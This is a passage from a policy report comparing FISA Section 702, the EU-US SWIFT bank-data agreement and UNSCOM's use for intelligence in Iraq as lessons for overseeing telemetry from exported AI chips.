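Congress passed two short extensions of FISA Section 702 in April 2026 while it argued over reforms. In June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist without known national-security experience, as acting intelligence director, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The section was automatically repealed on 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

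Collection under Section 702 has continued despite the law's lapse, because the law lets an existing yearly approval run its course and the FISA court granted one in March. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that the approval runs until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Providers that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

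In November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to restore it before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Some supporters hope to renew it through the annual defence bill, to which senators have attached the Chip Security Act. The question was still open in early December.

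### Whether oversight worked

| Point | Telephone records, 2006–2015 | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Finding contacts of particular terrorist groups | Foreign intelligence, which includes foreign affairs |
| Access | Trained NSA analysts; the FBI received reports | NSA, FBI, CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center |
| Retention | Five years | Generally five years, with exceptions |
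| Oversight | Court renewal about every 90 days | Yearly court approval; audits of FBI searches for Americans |
| Exceptions | Technical work; from March 2009, threats to life | Crime-only searches for litigation duties or threats to life |
| Consequences of breach | Court suspended routine access in 2009 | Court warning in 2022; tighter rules in 2024 |

Critics think the violations lasted too long for oversight to have worked. The NSA ran its alert list for more than two and a half years before any judge heard how it really operated. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that in 2022 the court imposed no restrictions on the FBI beyond those the FBI had proposed. According to the Cato Institute, no official was sanctioned. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that a newer court opinion reveals continuing FBI violations.

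Defenders of this oversight can point to the FBI's search totals, which fell by 94% in three years. The improper searches left records that Justice Department auditors could review, and without the court's opinion the public would probably not know that agents had looked up protesters and donors. The court's effect on the decline is harder to determine. Changing a default setting in the software may have reduced searches more than a judge's warning did. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 Act, and ODNI attributes the low numbers since then largely to technical and policy controls and to caution among agents.

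The totals also count proper and improper searches together, and agents may have given up some useful searches along with the bad ones. Over the same period, the other three agencies roughly doubled the number of terms linked to Americans that they used or approved for searches of message contents, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025. None of the totals includes searches that the software fails to record as searches. A breach rate from an independent auditor would be better evidence than any of these numbers.

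In both programmes, oversight seems to have been slow to notice breaches but fairly good at documenting them afterwards. It had the clearest effect when it took access or data away from the agencies, as Walton did with routine access and Congress did with the archive.

### A court for chip telemetry

Suppose 200,000 chips abroad report their locations to Commerce every night, and software compares those reports with an intelligence agency's watchlist of foreign companies and flags any match. This would work much like the NSA's alert list, because the software would look for every company on the watchlist whether or not anyone suspected it of smuggling. Officials might still sincerely describe it as sorting, since nobody opens a file unless there is a match.

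A court could stop this only if a statute defined which searches were lawful, and the June amendment does not limit the purposes of searches. If Congress added such a limit, the court would need query logs that record who searched, for which chip or owner, and why. The logs would have to cover automated comparisons, searches of any copies at other agencies, and searches for foreigners. The logging rule in section 702 applies only to search terms that concern Americans, so copying it would leave out most of the owners in a record of exported chips.

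Someone independent of Commerce would have to check the logs. An auditor who read only the agency's written description would have to rely on it, as the court did in 2006, so the auditor should also be able to question engineers and test the software. The Justice Department was independent enough to catch the NSA's violations, but it prosecutes chip smugglers and would want this data for its own cases. An inspector general might be better. The European Union has gone further by placing its own overseer in the US Treasury to monitor searches of European bank data.

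The court would also need the power to suspend access to the data. Walton's order is a good model because it separated collection from use. Chips could keep reporting their locations while a judge let only named smuggling investigators search the data, so a suspension would not create a gap in the record for smugglers to exploit. Shutting off chips does immediate damage, so the court should probably have to approve each shut-off in advance, except in emergencies.

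Foreign chip owners would still have trouble getting a hearing. The surveillance court meets in secret and doesn't tell targets about its cases. A provider can challenge an order to hand over data, and the court has 30 days to rule. For chips, the closest equivalent to a provider would be Nvidia or whoever runs the landmark servers, but a company that depends on the Commerce Department for licences has little reason to challenge an order on a customer's behalf.

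A chip owner who sued in an ordinary court would have to prove an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or certainly would. A chip owner could more easily prove collection, since it would know that its chips were reporting data, but it could rarely prove that an intelligence agency had searched the data afterwards.

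Even if a court agreed to hear the owner's case, few of the rules were written to protect the owner. Many minimisation rules protect "U.S. persons", and a company counts as one only if it is incorporated in the United States. A Malaysian data-centre company would not qualify, and neither would an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary. A Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary generally would, unless a foreign government openly controlled it. Foreigners get some protection because officials must report improper targeting of them to the court, but the warrant requirement that reformers want would apply only to searches for Americans.

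An executive order of October 2022 avoids the problem of standing. It lets individuals in qualifying countries complain about US signals intelligence and obtain a binding review without first proving that anyone collected their data. Companies can't use this process, and it probably wouldn't cover data that Commerce gathered under an export law. Congress could create a similar process for chip owners, so that a company could ask an independent reviewer to check the logs for searches of its chips. Putting this in the statute would be safer, because a President can revoke an executive order.

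## European bank-transfer data used by the US Treasury

The European Union has an overseer in the US Treasury who checks searches of records from SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. SWIFT is a bank-owned Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks in more than 200 countries. A message can include names, addresses, account numbers and national identification numbers, so a few years of messages would show who pays whom across borders.

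Chip telemetry would raise a similar problem. A private company would hold commercial data from customers worldwide, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong, and one government would want it for security purposes. In SWIFT's case, the EU was able to bargain with the US and obtained written limits on what it could do with the data.

### How the Treasury got the data

Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over payment messages, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The Treasury called the project the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. Its orders were administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues without a judge's approval, and they relied on IEEPA, the emergency statute that President Trump later used for his tariffs. SWIFT kept all its messages on two identical servers,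 one in Europe and one in the United States. The message for a payment from Milan to Madrid was therefore also stored in the United States, where American law applied.

Most Europeans learned of the Treasury's use of bank-transfer data in June 2006, when the New York Times and other newspapers revealed it. In response, the Treasury published promises the next year about its handling of the data, and an independent reviewer appointed by the European Commission twice concluded that it was keeping them. But the promises were one-sided, and the Treasury continued to subpoena the data.

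On 1 January 2010 SWIFT split its storage into two zones, so many European messages no longer had an American copy, and the Treasury needed Europe's consent to obtain them. EU governments had approved an interim agreement that was to apply from 1 February (Council of the European Union, 2009), but the European Parliament rejected it on 11 February. Negotiators then produced a stricter text, the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010). The two sides signed it on 28 June, Parliament accepted it in July, and it took effect on 1 August.

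Moving the servers gave Europe more bargaining power than four years of complaints had. A country that wants a say over chip telemetry might likewise insist that the logs be stored within its borders. This would protect the country less if Nvidia held the logs, because US law can require many American companies to hand over data they store abroad.

### What the agreement permits

The table sets out the rules in the text annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010).

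| Point | Rule | Where the text leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Terrorism and its financing only | The definition of terrorism covers some threats to property and many kinds of support |
| Access | Counter-terrorism analysts, plus technical, management and oversight staff | Search results can go to police and security agencies in other countries |
| Retention | Five years from receipt | No fixed limit for data that a search has extracted |
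| Oversight | Checks on requests, checks on searches, regular joint reviews | The Treasury controls access to the evidence |
| Exceptions | An urgent threat can justify sharing with a third country without a member state's consent | No general national-interest exception |
| Consequences of breach | Immediate suspension; either side can also terminate on six months' notice | No penalties for officials and no new rights for individuals |

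Unlike ECRA's confidentiality rule, the purpose limit covers use inside the government, even within a single office. The director of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control gives final approval to the data requests, and that office also enforces sanctions on countries such as Iran. Payment records would help with sanctions work, but under the agreement the Treasury may not use the European data for it unless the case also concerns terrorism.

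The agreement also bans "data mining or any other type of algorithmic or automated profiling", so analysts can't use software to search everyone's payments for suspicious patterns. They must start with existing evidence linking a particular person or organisation to terrorism, record that link, and keep the search narrow. The Treasury must store the data separately, may not connect it to another database, and may copy it only for backup. The NSA's alert list, which compared each day's phone records with thousands of unchecked numbers, would have broken these rules.

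A chip law could copy most of this, but a total ban on automated searches would defeat the law's purpose. Terrorism investigators often start with a name, whereas the first sign of smuggling may be a chip that reports from the wrong country. The law would have to let software compare each chip's location with its licence but forbid it from checking the owners against unrelated watchlists.

### Europol's check on requests

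The Treasury receives data in bulk and searches it later. Before SWIFT sends anything, Europol, the EU's police agency, must verify that the Treasury has clearly identified the data, shown why it is necessary and requested as little as possible. The Treasury also may not request data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the EU's system for ordinary euro transfers. Once Europol approves the request, it becomes binding in Europe.

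Europol approved the first four requests, but its Joint Supervisory Body, a group of national privacy regulators, inspected them and reported in March 2011 that they were too abstract for anyone to tell whether they met the test. *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*, from the European digital-rights network EDRi, says the requests asked in general terms for broad types of data.

In a later follow-up, quoted in Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*, the supervisory body identified a "clear tension" between narrow requests and the programme. The Treasury wants a large archive because it doesn't yet know which names it will need to search for. With better paperwork, it can explain why it needs payment data from one region and not another, but most of the people in the archive will still be innocent. The supervisory body thought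 legislators had to decide whether keeping such an archive was proportionate.

The public couldn't easily judge how far Europol had improved. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained after Europol refused to release the supervisory body's report on a second inspection, as Nielsen (2014) reported for EUobserver. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, needed to read the report to decide whether Europol was right to withhold it, but Europol said it couldn't let her. The obstacle was a set of "technical modalities" that neither Parliament nor the Council had ever received for approval. When she closed the case, the Ombudsman asked Parliament whether an agreement with a foreign government should be able to stop her from doing her job.

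The requests became more detailed. From December 2018 to November 2021, Europol received 33 requests, averaging 136 pages each, and verified all of them, taking about two days on average. It never needed to ask for more information, which the European Commission attributes to better documentation, much of it prompted by Europol's earlier questions.

EDPS (2019), an inspection report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, judges that Europol handled the Treasury's requests well overall and paid attention to detail. But the Treasury justified its choice of countries and message types by citing a yearly analysis that Europol had never seen. Nobody checked that SWIFT and Europol had received the same request, so the process relied on the Treasury being honest and not making mistakes. The inspectors also found that Europol had kept every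 request since 2010, although its own procedure called for destroying them after five years.

Europol also has an incentive to approve the US Treasury's requests, because nearly half of the programme's leads go to Europol and EU member states. A lead is a summary of one payment that is relevant to an investigation. This incentive doesn't mean that Europol approves bad requests, and its knowledge of terrorism helps it judge whether data are necessary. Still, a privacy regulator would have less reason to avoid refusing a request. The same problem would arise if a country that received smuggling tips from chip telemetry had to approve requests for more telemetry.

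### Overseers who can stop a search

The most unusual part of the agreement is that independent overseers can watch each search as it happens, block it, or ask the analyst to justify it. The European Commission appoints one of them, subject to American consent and a security clearance. SWIFT appoints three others, who work full time.

Between December 2018 and November 2021, Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, including searches of data stored in the United States. The overseers checked every search within a working day. They questioned 697 (about 2%) and blocked 114 (about 0.4%) because they considered the search terms too broad. If an overseer checks a search after it has run, the Treasury doesn't pass on the results until the check is complete.

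A low block rate could mean either careful analysts or lenient overseers. The overseers' willingness to hold up requests from the European side, which had demanded the safeguards, suggests that they applied the test seriously. European authorities asked for 508 searches during the period, and the Treasury couldn't process 44 of them without more evidence of a link to terrorism.

The SWIFT overseers see the searches themselves, whereas the surveillance court relied on the NSA's own description of its alert list. The overseers' workload is manageable, at about 828 searches a month. Overseers of chip telemetry could not individually check 200,000 chip locations compared every night, so they would have to approve the comparison rule in advance and then examine the matches.

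### Deletion and onward sharing

The Treasury has mostly kept to the five-year limit, with one known lapse. While moving data to new storage, it accidentally saved an extra copy of raw data, even though outside auditors were watching the transfer. It deleted the originals from its searchable database on schedule in March 2020 but didn't discover the extra copy until September. The auditors watched the Treasury delete the copy a week later and confirmed that no backups remained. Analysts couldn't have searched the copy, so the harm was probably slight.

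The European Commission's short report to Parliament and the Council, *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), nevertheless states that the Treasury deletes all "non-extracted data" within five years. The lapse appears only in the longer staff document.

The term "non-extracted" also narrows the five-year limit, because a message counts as extracted once an analyst opens it, even for a few seconds. The Treasury may then keep the message for as long as it is needed for an investigation or prosecution. Most opened messages are not used further, but the European reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes them. During the three-year period, the Treasury identified no extracted data for deletion, though it was working on software that would put unused messages back under the five-year limit.

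A similar gap could undo a retention limit on chip data. If every location record an official viewed became part of an investigation file, the official could preserve a data centre's history just by viewing it. The law should probably require a written reason before anyone exempts a record from the ordinary deletion schedule.

The Treasury may share only what it finds through individual searches, and only for counter-terrorism. Sharing information about an EU citizen or resident outside the EU generally requires the consent of the member state concerned or an existing arrangement with that state. In the three years to November 2021, the Treasury sent 132 reports to authorities in countries outside the EU, all under existing arrangements. The European reviewers didn't receive a list of those countries, and the agreement doesn't require one.

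Recipients may use the information only as a lead and must find other evidence for a trial. This protects defendants from convictions based on secret bank records, but it also keeps the programme from being examined in court. The Treasury told the reviewers that it couldn't track when investigators had used leads to gather evidence. Many reports to foreign agencies don't mention the programme, which makes it harder for a court or regulator to recognise that the agreement limits how the information can be used.

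Individuals have done little to enforce the rules. They can ask, through their national privacy regulator, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but not whether it holds their data. The Treasury received no such requests in the latest review period, and nobody has brought a claim for redress in the US since the agreement began. The Treasury may be complying well, but people also have little reason to complain if they don't know that an analyst has searched for them.

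### The joint reviews

European and American officials review the agreement together every few years. For the sixth review, in March 2022, the European team had access to the search logs and chose 20 searches to examine closely, although the Treasury withheld some classified details of ongoing investigations. The reviewers found no breaches in those 20 searches.

Twenty searches out of 29,807 are too few to rule out occasional misuse, so the overseers' daily work is better evidence. The reviewers were also partly reviewing a programme their own governments valued, and the Treasury could check their report for secrets before publication. Even so, they recorded the retention lapse and pressed for better deletion.

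The European Commission was "overall satisfied" with the safeguards. It also cited a November 2020 conclusion by the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, that the programme appropriately protected privacy. The board has been a weaker safeguard since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

The report on the sixth review, dated November 2022, appears to be the latest available. Officials had agreed to hold the next review in early 2024, but neither side seems to have published the results. The agreement requires regular reviews but sets no deadline for them.

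### The 2013 dispute

In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster TV Globo reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden named SWIFT as an NSA target. Der Spiegel, a German magazine, then reported that the agency had collected SWIFT data in several ways, including from banks' printer traffic. If the reports were true, the NSA was getting some payment data without sending a request to Europol or letting an overseer see its searches. SWIFT said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to its network.

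Cecilia Malmström, the EU commissioner for home affairs, asked the US government for an explanation and opened consultations under the agreement. On 23 October Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for suspending the agreement. Supporters wanted a technical investigation and saw little point in supervising one supply of data if the Americans were secretly taking another. Opponents worried about losing terrorism leads. The vote wasn't binding, since only the Commission could propose a suspension and the member states' governments would then decide.

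On 27 November the Commission concluded that the consultations had produced no evidence of a breach and did not propose suspending the agreement. It had relied largely on American explanations and written assurances. It had not inspected the NSA's systems, and the agreement gave it no right to do so.

The finding did not rule out that the NSA had SWIFT data. Under the agreement, a party may suspend only if the other has breached its obligations. Either party can terminate for any reason, but termination takes six months. Parliament had asked for suspension, which required proof of a breach that the EU had no independent way to get.

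Suspension would also have been a strange response to the allegation, because it would have stopped the transfers that overseers could monitor and left open the NSA's alleged routes to the data. It might still have worked as pressure, since the Treasury valued the programme, but it would have harmed Europe too.

### Data from outside the agreement

One question in the dispute was whether the Treasury had misused data that SWIFT supplied under the agreement. The press reports didn't allege this, and the published reviews contain no case of the Treasury using such data for another purpose. Secret misuse is possible, but the overseers would make it fairly difficult, at least within the Treasury's system.

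The agreement's main safeguards apply to "Provided Data", meaning the data SWIFT gives the Treasury on request. Another agency, such as the NSA, could intercept the same payment message at a bank in another country, and the five-year limit, the ban on data mining and the oversight would not apply to that copy.

The EU had a reasonable counterargument, because the United States as a whole, not just the Treasury, signed the agreement and promised to take appropriate steps to achieve its purpose. Europol's check would mean little if another American agency could take the messages from SWIFT's European servers. The Treasury seemed to accept part of this argument, since it gave assurances on behalf of the whole government.

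The European Commission had the Treasury reaffirm those assurances for the sixth review, but they were still carefully limited. The Treasury stated that since August 2010 no US agency had collected payment messages "from the Designated Provider in the European Union", meaning SWIFT, except as the agreement allowed. It also stated that nobody had used subpoenas as another way to get data stored in the EU. Read literally, neither statement rules out intercepting messages at banks, or at companies that connect banks to SWIFT from outside Europe.

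This gap may matter in practice. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published files suggesting that the NSA had broken into EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to SWIFT. EastNets denied it. The Treasury's assurance could have been true even if the files were accurate, because any data taken from EastNets would not have come from SWIFT in the EU.

In a chip agreement, governments could promise that none of their agencies would collect the same data in other ways. But states rarely promise not to spy, and such a promise would be hard to verify. Many arms-control treaties instead protect "national technical means", a state's own intelligence collection for checking compliance.

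A rule against using the supplied data to help with that collection would be easier to enforce. If an inspector receives a data centre's floor plan, for example, the agreement could forbid an intelligence agency from using it to choose where to put a wiretap. Overseers could then check the access logs for intelligence staff, but they could not tell what an inspector had passed on from memory.

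## UN weapons inspections in Iraq and their use for intelligence

In 1999 American newspapers reported that governments had gained intelligence from the UN's disarmament of Iraq, both from what inspectors told them and from equipment that technicians had hidden in the monitoring system. The inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), worked mainly with people and equipment lent by governments.

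### What UNSCOM was for

UN Security Council resolution 687 (1991), adopted after the Gulf War, required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect any site it chose and help the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) deal with Iraq's nuclear programme. Resolution 715, adopted later that year, added long-term monitoring. Inspectors could arrive without notice, read documents, question staff and install cameras. Iraq had little right to shield anything from them, although in 1996 UNSCOM agreed to send only small teams into sites that Iraq declared sensitive.

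The mandate was a purpose limit on UNSCOM itself, which had authority to look only for banned weapons and the means of making or hiding them. But neither resolution restricted what governments could do with information that their nationals brought home, and UNSCOM didn't owe Iraq confidentiality. Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA and later UNSCOM's successor, told Scoblic and Rice in *Anticipating Inspections* that the IAEA's agreements with states make the information that states provide confidential, whereas the new commission had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to the Security Council. The same had been true of UNSCOM.

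In resolution 715, the UN Security Council encouraged governments to help "in cash and in kind", and governments mostly provided staff and other help in kind. More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, according to *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999). Most were seconded, meaning their governments lent them to the UN and kept paying them. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, but it didn't cover people still on a government's payroll. UNSCOM had a good reason to borrow inspectors, since few people outside governments know what a biological weapons plant looks like. An inspectorate for AI chips would have the same difficulty, because most of the experts work for a handful of companies and spy agencies.

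### What governments learned

In 1991 American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, told the Washington Post that he "reacted very strongly" and stopped the practice (Gellman 1999). He couldn't stop conversations after the inspectors went home, and an inspector about to return to a job in a defence ministry can hardly refuse to talk to it. A senior US official told reporters in January 1999 that Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but that Washington had of course debriefed them afterwards.

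UNSCOM also took part in eavesdropping. Its leaders had concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, and that the security units hiding them also guarded President Saddam Hussein. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine on UNSCOM's staff, proposed recording those units' radio traffic, and Ekeus approved the missions the next year. Analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States decoded the recordings, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Ekeus said he had warned Security Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

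UNSCOM couldn't break the codes itself, so it depended on national agencies to return the results. In September 1996 Ekeus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had undertaken three "special collection missions" since January and had not seen the data from any of them (quoted in Gellman 1999).

The United States took over the operation in March 1998 and automated it. At UNSCOM, it let only Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. US officials later said they had passed on everything relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. They said this material had proved of little value. UNSCOM could not check these claims. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to the National Security Agency's headquarters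 to look at the raw intercepts.

US officials called the extra information a bonus that fell within UNSCOM's mandate. They were right that listening to the units hiding weapons inevitably meant hearing Saddam's bodyguards too. That explains how Washington got the information, but the Security Council could still have required analysts to discard anything unrelated to weapons, much as US surveillance rules limit what agencies may keep about Americans.

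### The hidden collection

On 2 March 1999 Gellman reported a separate operation that UNSCOM's leaders had not approved. UNSCOM used cameras to monitor more than 300 sites in Iraq, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built and maintained the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid eavesdropping equipment in the stations. The equipment picked up ordinary military communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops. One inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

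The United States already had access to the intercepts that UNSCOM knew about. One US official said it wanted its own channel because a multinational body "might or might not continue to operate as it was operating". Gellman's sources said that the CIA told Duelfer about the channel so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere, but did not tell Ekeus or Butler. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the chief engineer over how little the engineer disclosed.

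Ekeus doubted the story because the stations stood outdoors and Iraqi technicians were always taking them apart, so he thought they would have noticed anything that didn't belong. But some of UNSCOM's technical staff had detected radio bursts they couldn't identify, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad reportedly guessed that the Americans were running an interception operation from the UN's offices. The report about the Iranian also came from unnamed officials, so it is not independent confirmation. The best evidence may be the US government's response. Until the week before, it had seemed to deny categorically that it had placed agents on UN teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. When Gellman asked again, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the denial.

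Ritter went further in his memoir *Iraq Confidential* (2005), alleging that CIA officers joined a June 1996 inspection that coincided with a planned coup. He had fallen out with the US government by the time the book came out, and the CIA has not confirmed his account.

| Claim | Who admitted or alleged it | Who denied or doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington debriefed American inspectors | A senior US official admitted it | Nobody, though officials denied that inspectors reported separately while on a team |
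| Washington kept some of the jointly collected intercepts | US officials admitted it | Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anybody |
| The purpose was partly to undermine Saddam | Unnamed advisers to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan alleged it | The State Department denied it; Annan's spokesman said he had no evidence |
| The camera network hid a separate US operation | Unnamed US officials and documents, as reported by Gellman | Ekeus doubted it; Butler said he knew nothing of it |
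| Inspection files guided air strikes | William Arkin, a defence analyst, alleged it | Officials said the strikes were meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes |

Some denials were narrower than they sounded. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, point out that the State Department denied working with UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime", which left open whether an operation with another purpose had produced information that could help undermine it. The accusers also had motives. Annan's aides reportedly wanted Butler to go because they thought the Council would never lift its sanctions on Iraq while he ran the inspections.

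### The air strikes of December 1998

American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December 1998. Arkin studied the list of 100 targets and spoke to almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings "became the basis for the targeting folders". By his count, 49 targets belonged to the Iraqi regime itself and only 13 related to chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles. The planners had picked out the barracks of individual guard battalions and the office of Saddam's chief of staff.

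The list shows that the United States knew much more about Saddam's guards than it had in 1991, but not how it learned this. Satellites, defectors and the Americans' own intercepts could all have contributed. The London Times, as quoted by Dixon, also reported that US officials said some of the intelligence from the joint eavesdropping was used in the bombing. Inspections therefore probably informed the strikes to some extent. Arkin's stronger claim about the folders relies on unnamed sources.

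Some of this use was close to UNSCOM's purpose. UNSCOM's cameras monitored the missile factories on the list, and its inspectors had recorded which machines Iraq couldn't replace. Destroying the factories arguably continued disarmament by force, but that argument is harder to make for the chief of staff's office.

The strikes also gave Iraq a practical reason to resent inspection. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, insisted on bombing only sites that his staff had identified with high certainty. A building that inspectors had mapped was more likely to meet that standard than one they had never entered, so admitting inspectors made a site easier to bomb. A data centre operator might have the same worry about handing over a rack layout.

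### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq had stopped most of UNSCOM's work before newspapers reported the eavesdropping. It banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It relented in November under threat of attack, but in December Butler reported new obstruction. He withdrew his staff for their safety before the bombing began. FAIR, an American media watchdog, has criticised newspapers for writing that Iraq expelled the inspectors. After the strikes, Iraq refused to let them return.

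The press reports in January strengthened the case of UNSCOM's opponents on the Security Council. Russia demanded Butler's resignation and a UN investigation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and no published UN investigation followed. Blix told Scoblic and Rice that he had not looked into UNSCOM's practices and didn't think he needed to. Governments that had used the inspections for their own ends faced no penalty. The founding resolutions had never forbidden such use, so it is unclear what rule those governments could have been accused of breaking.

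The Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, how to restart inspections. Fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. One of them was Duelfer, the deputy whom the CIA had reportedly told about the hidden equipment. The panel nevertheless proposed clear rules against secondary use in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999). It said that the UN should employ inspectors directly wherever possible and buy its monitoring equipment independently. It also said that intelligence should flow only one way and that nobody should use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions.

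On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999). The Council offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days, but Iraq rejected the offer.

### Intelligence in, but not out

The UN Security Council's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000), which Blix drafted, sets out UNMOVIC's safeguards. Inspectors would have UN contracts and salaries, so Article 100 of the UN Charter would apply to them. UNMOVIC could use experts lent free of charge only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. According to UNMOVIC, a small share of Iraq's oil revenue covered its costs, which made it less dependent on donors.

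Governments could still send intelligence, because defectors go to governments, not the UN. All of it would go through the chairman and one specialist office, whose head would test it critically and share it only with people the chairman named. The plan required the flow to be "one-way only". Blix said UNMOVIC was "not in the intelligence-trading business" and would give suppliers nothing in return. According to Nissman (2000) in *Iraq Report*, he also told a newspaper that he would immediately dismiss anyone who followed instructions from a government.

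| Point | UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | UNMOVIC, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Disarming Iraq; no limit on use by governments | Disarming Iraq; intelligence may only flow in |
| Access | Seconded staff, and the agencies that decoded intercepts | UN staff who needed the information |
| Retention | No deletion date; UNMOVIC inherited the archives | No deletion date |
| Oversight | Security Council | Security Council, with an advisory panel of experts and diplomats |
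| Exceptions | None, because there was no protection to lift | Lent experts; dialogue with intelligence suppliers |
| Consequences of breach | None written | Dismissal of staff, but nothing for governments |

The one-way rule is simpler to apply than a purpose limit because an official can refuse to send a file without deciding whether its use is legitimate. But the rule has gaps. The plan let UNMOVIC tell suppliers what interested it, which also showed them what it didn't know. A government could suggest a site it was curious about and read the results in UNMOVIC's reports to the Security Council. Inspectors also usually go home when their UN contracts end, and could take what they learned with them.

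### The test in 2002 and 2003

Iraq admitted UNMOVIC only in November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely, and the inspections lasted less than four months. Security Council Resolution 1441, passed that month, let UNMOVIC and the IAEA choose their own inspectors. An early American draft would have let the Council's permanent members put their own representatives on inspection teams.

No public evidence has emerged that any government hid equipment in UNMOVIC's systems or ran agents on its staff. That is a better record than UNSCOM's, but UNMOVIC's inspections lasted only four months, and outsiders learned about the hidden intelligence collection in UNSCOM's camera network only three years after it began. In January 2003, Saddam accused the inspectors of intelligence work but published no proof.

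The one-way rule was weakest where UNMOVIC still had to borrow equipment. From February 2003, American U-2 aircraft photographed Iraq on its behalf. American pilots flew them, so the US government could hardly avoid seeing the pictures, whatever the plan required. In 2004, Australia's public broadcaster reported that intelligence agencies had listened to Blix's mobile phone while he was in Iraq. Blix said he had suspected something like this but had no proof. If the report was right, the agencies had bypassed the rule, as the NSA allegedly bypassed the European agreement by taking bank messages outside it.

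### Would Iraq have obstructed anyway?

Defenders of American policy reply that the spying changed little, because Iraq had cheated from the start. The dates mostly support them. Iraq concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995, before the joint eavesdropping or the hidden collection began. In June 1996 the Security Council deplored Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors to certain sites, in a resolution included in the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). All the 1998 bans came before the spying was exposed. Even with UNMOVIC's safeguards in place, Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years and admitted them only under threat of war.

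Iraq may have known more than the newspapers reported. It had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and Iraqi officers used code words on the radio, perhaps because they suspected someone was listening. The exposure also affected other governments. Butler told associates that using UNSCOM as cover could only help "those who reject meaningful efforts at arms control". The State Department's spokesman answered that UNSCOM was unique and set no precedent, because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But that distinction makes the damage more serious for a voluntary agreement, since a state that fears espionage can decline to join. Iran has since made similar complaints about nuclear inspectors.

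The reply also relies on the assumption that Iraq obstructed inspectors only to protect weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of the kind they were looking for, so by the late 1990s Iraqi guards may sometimes have blocked inspectors to protect the president's movements. UNSCOM could not tell which motive was at work, because the same units were responsible for protecting both the weapons and the president. A government that keeps its military logistics on the same chips as its AI models could have a similarly honest reason to turn inspectors away, and inspectors would have trouble telling its refusal from cheating.

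## Nuclear safeguards information at the International Atomic Energy Agency

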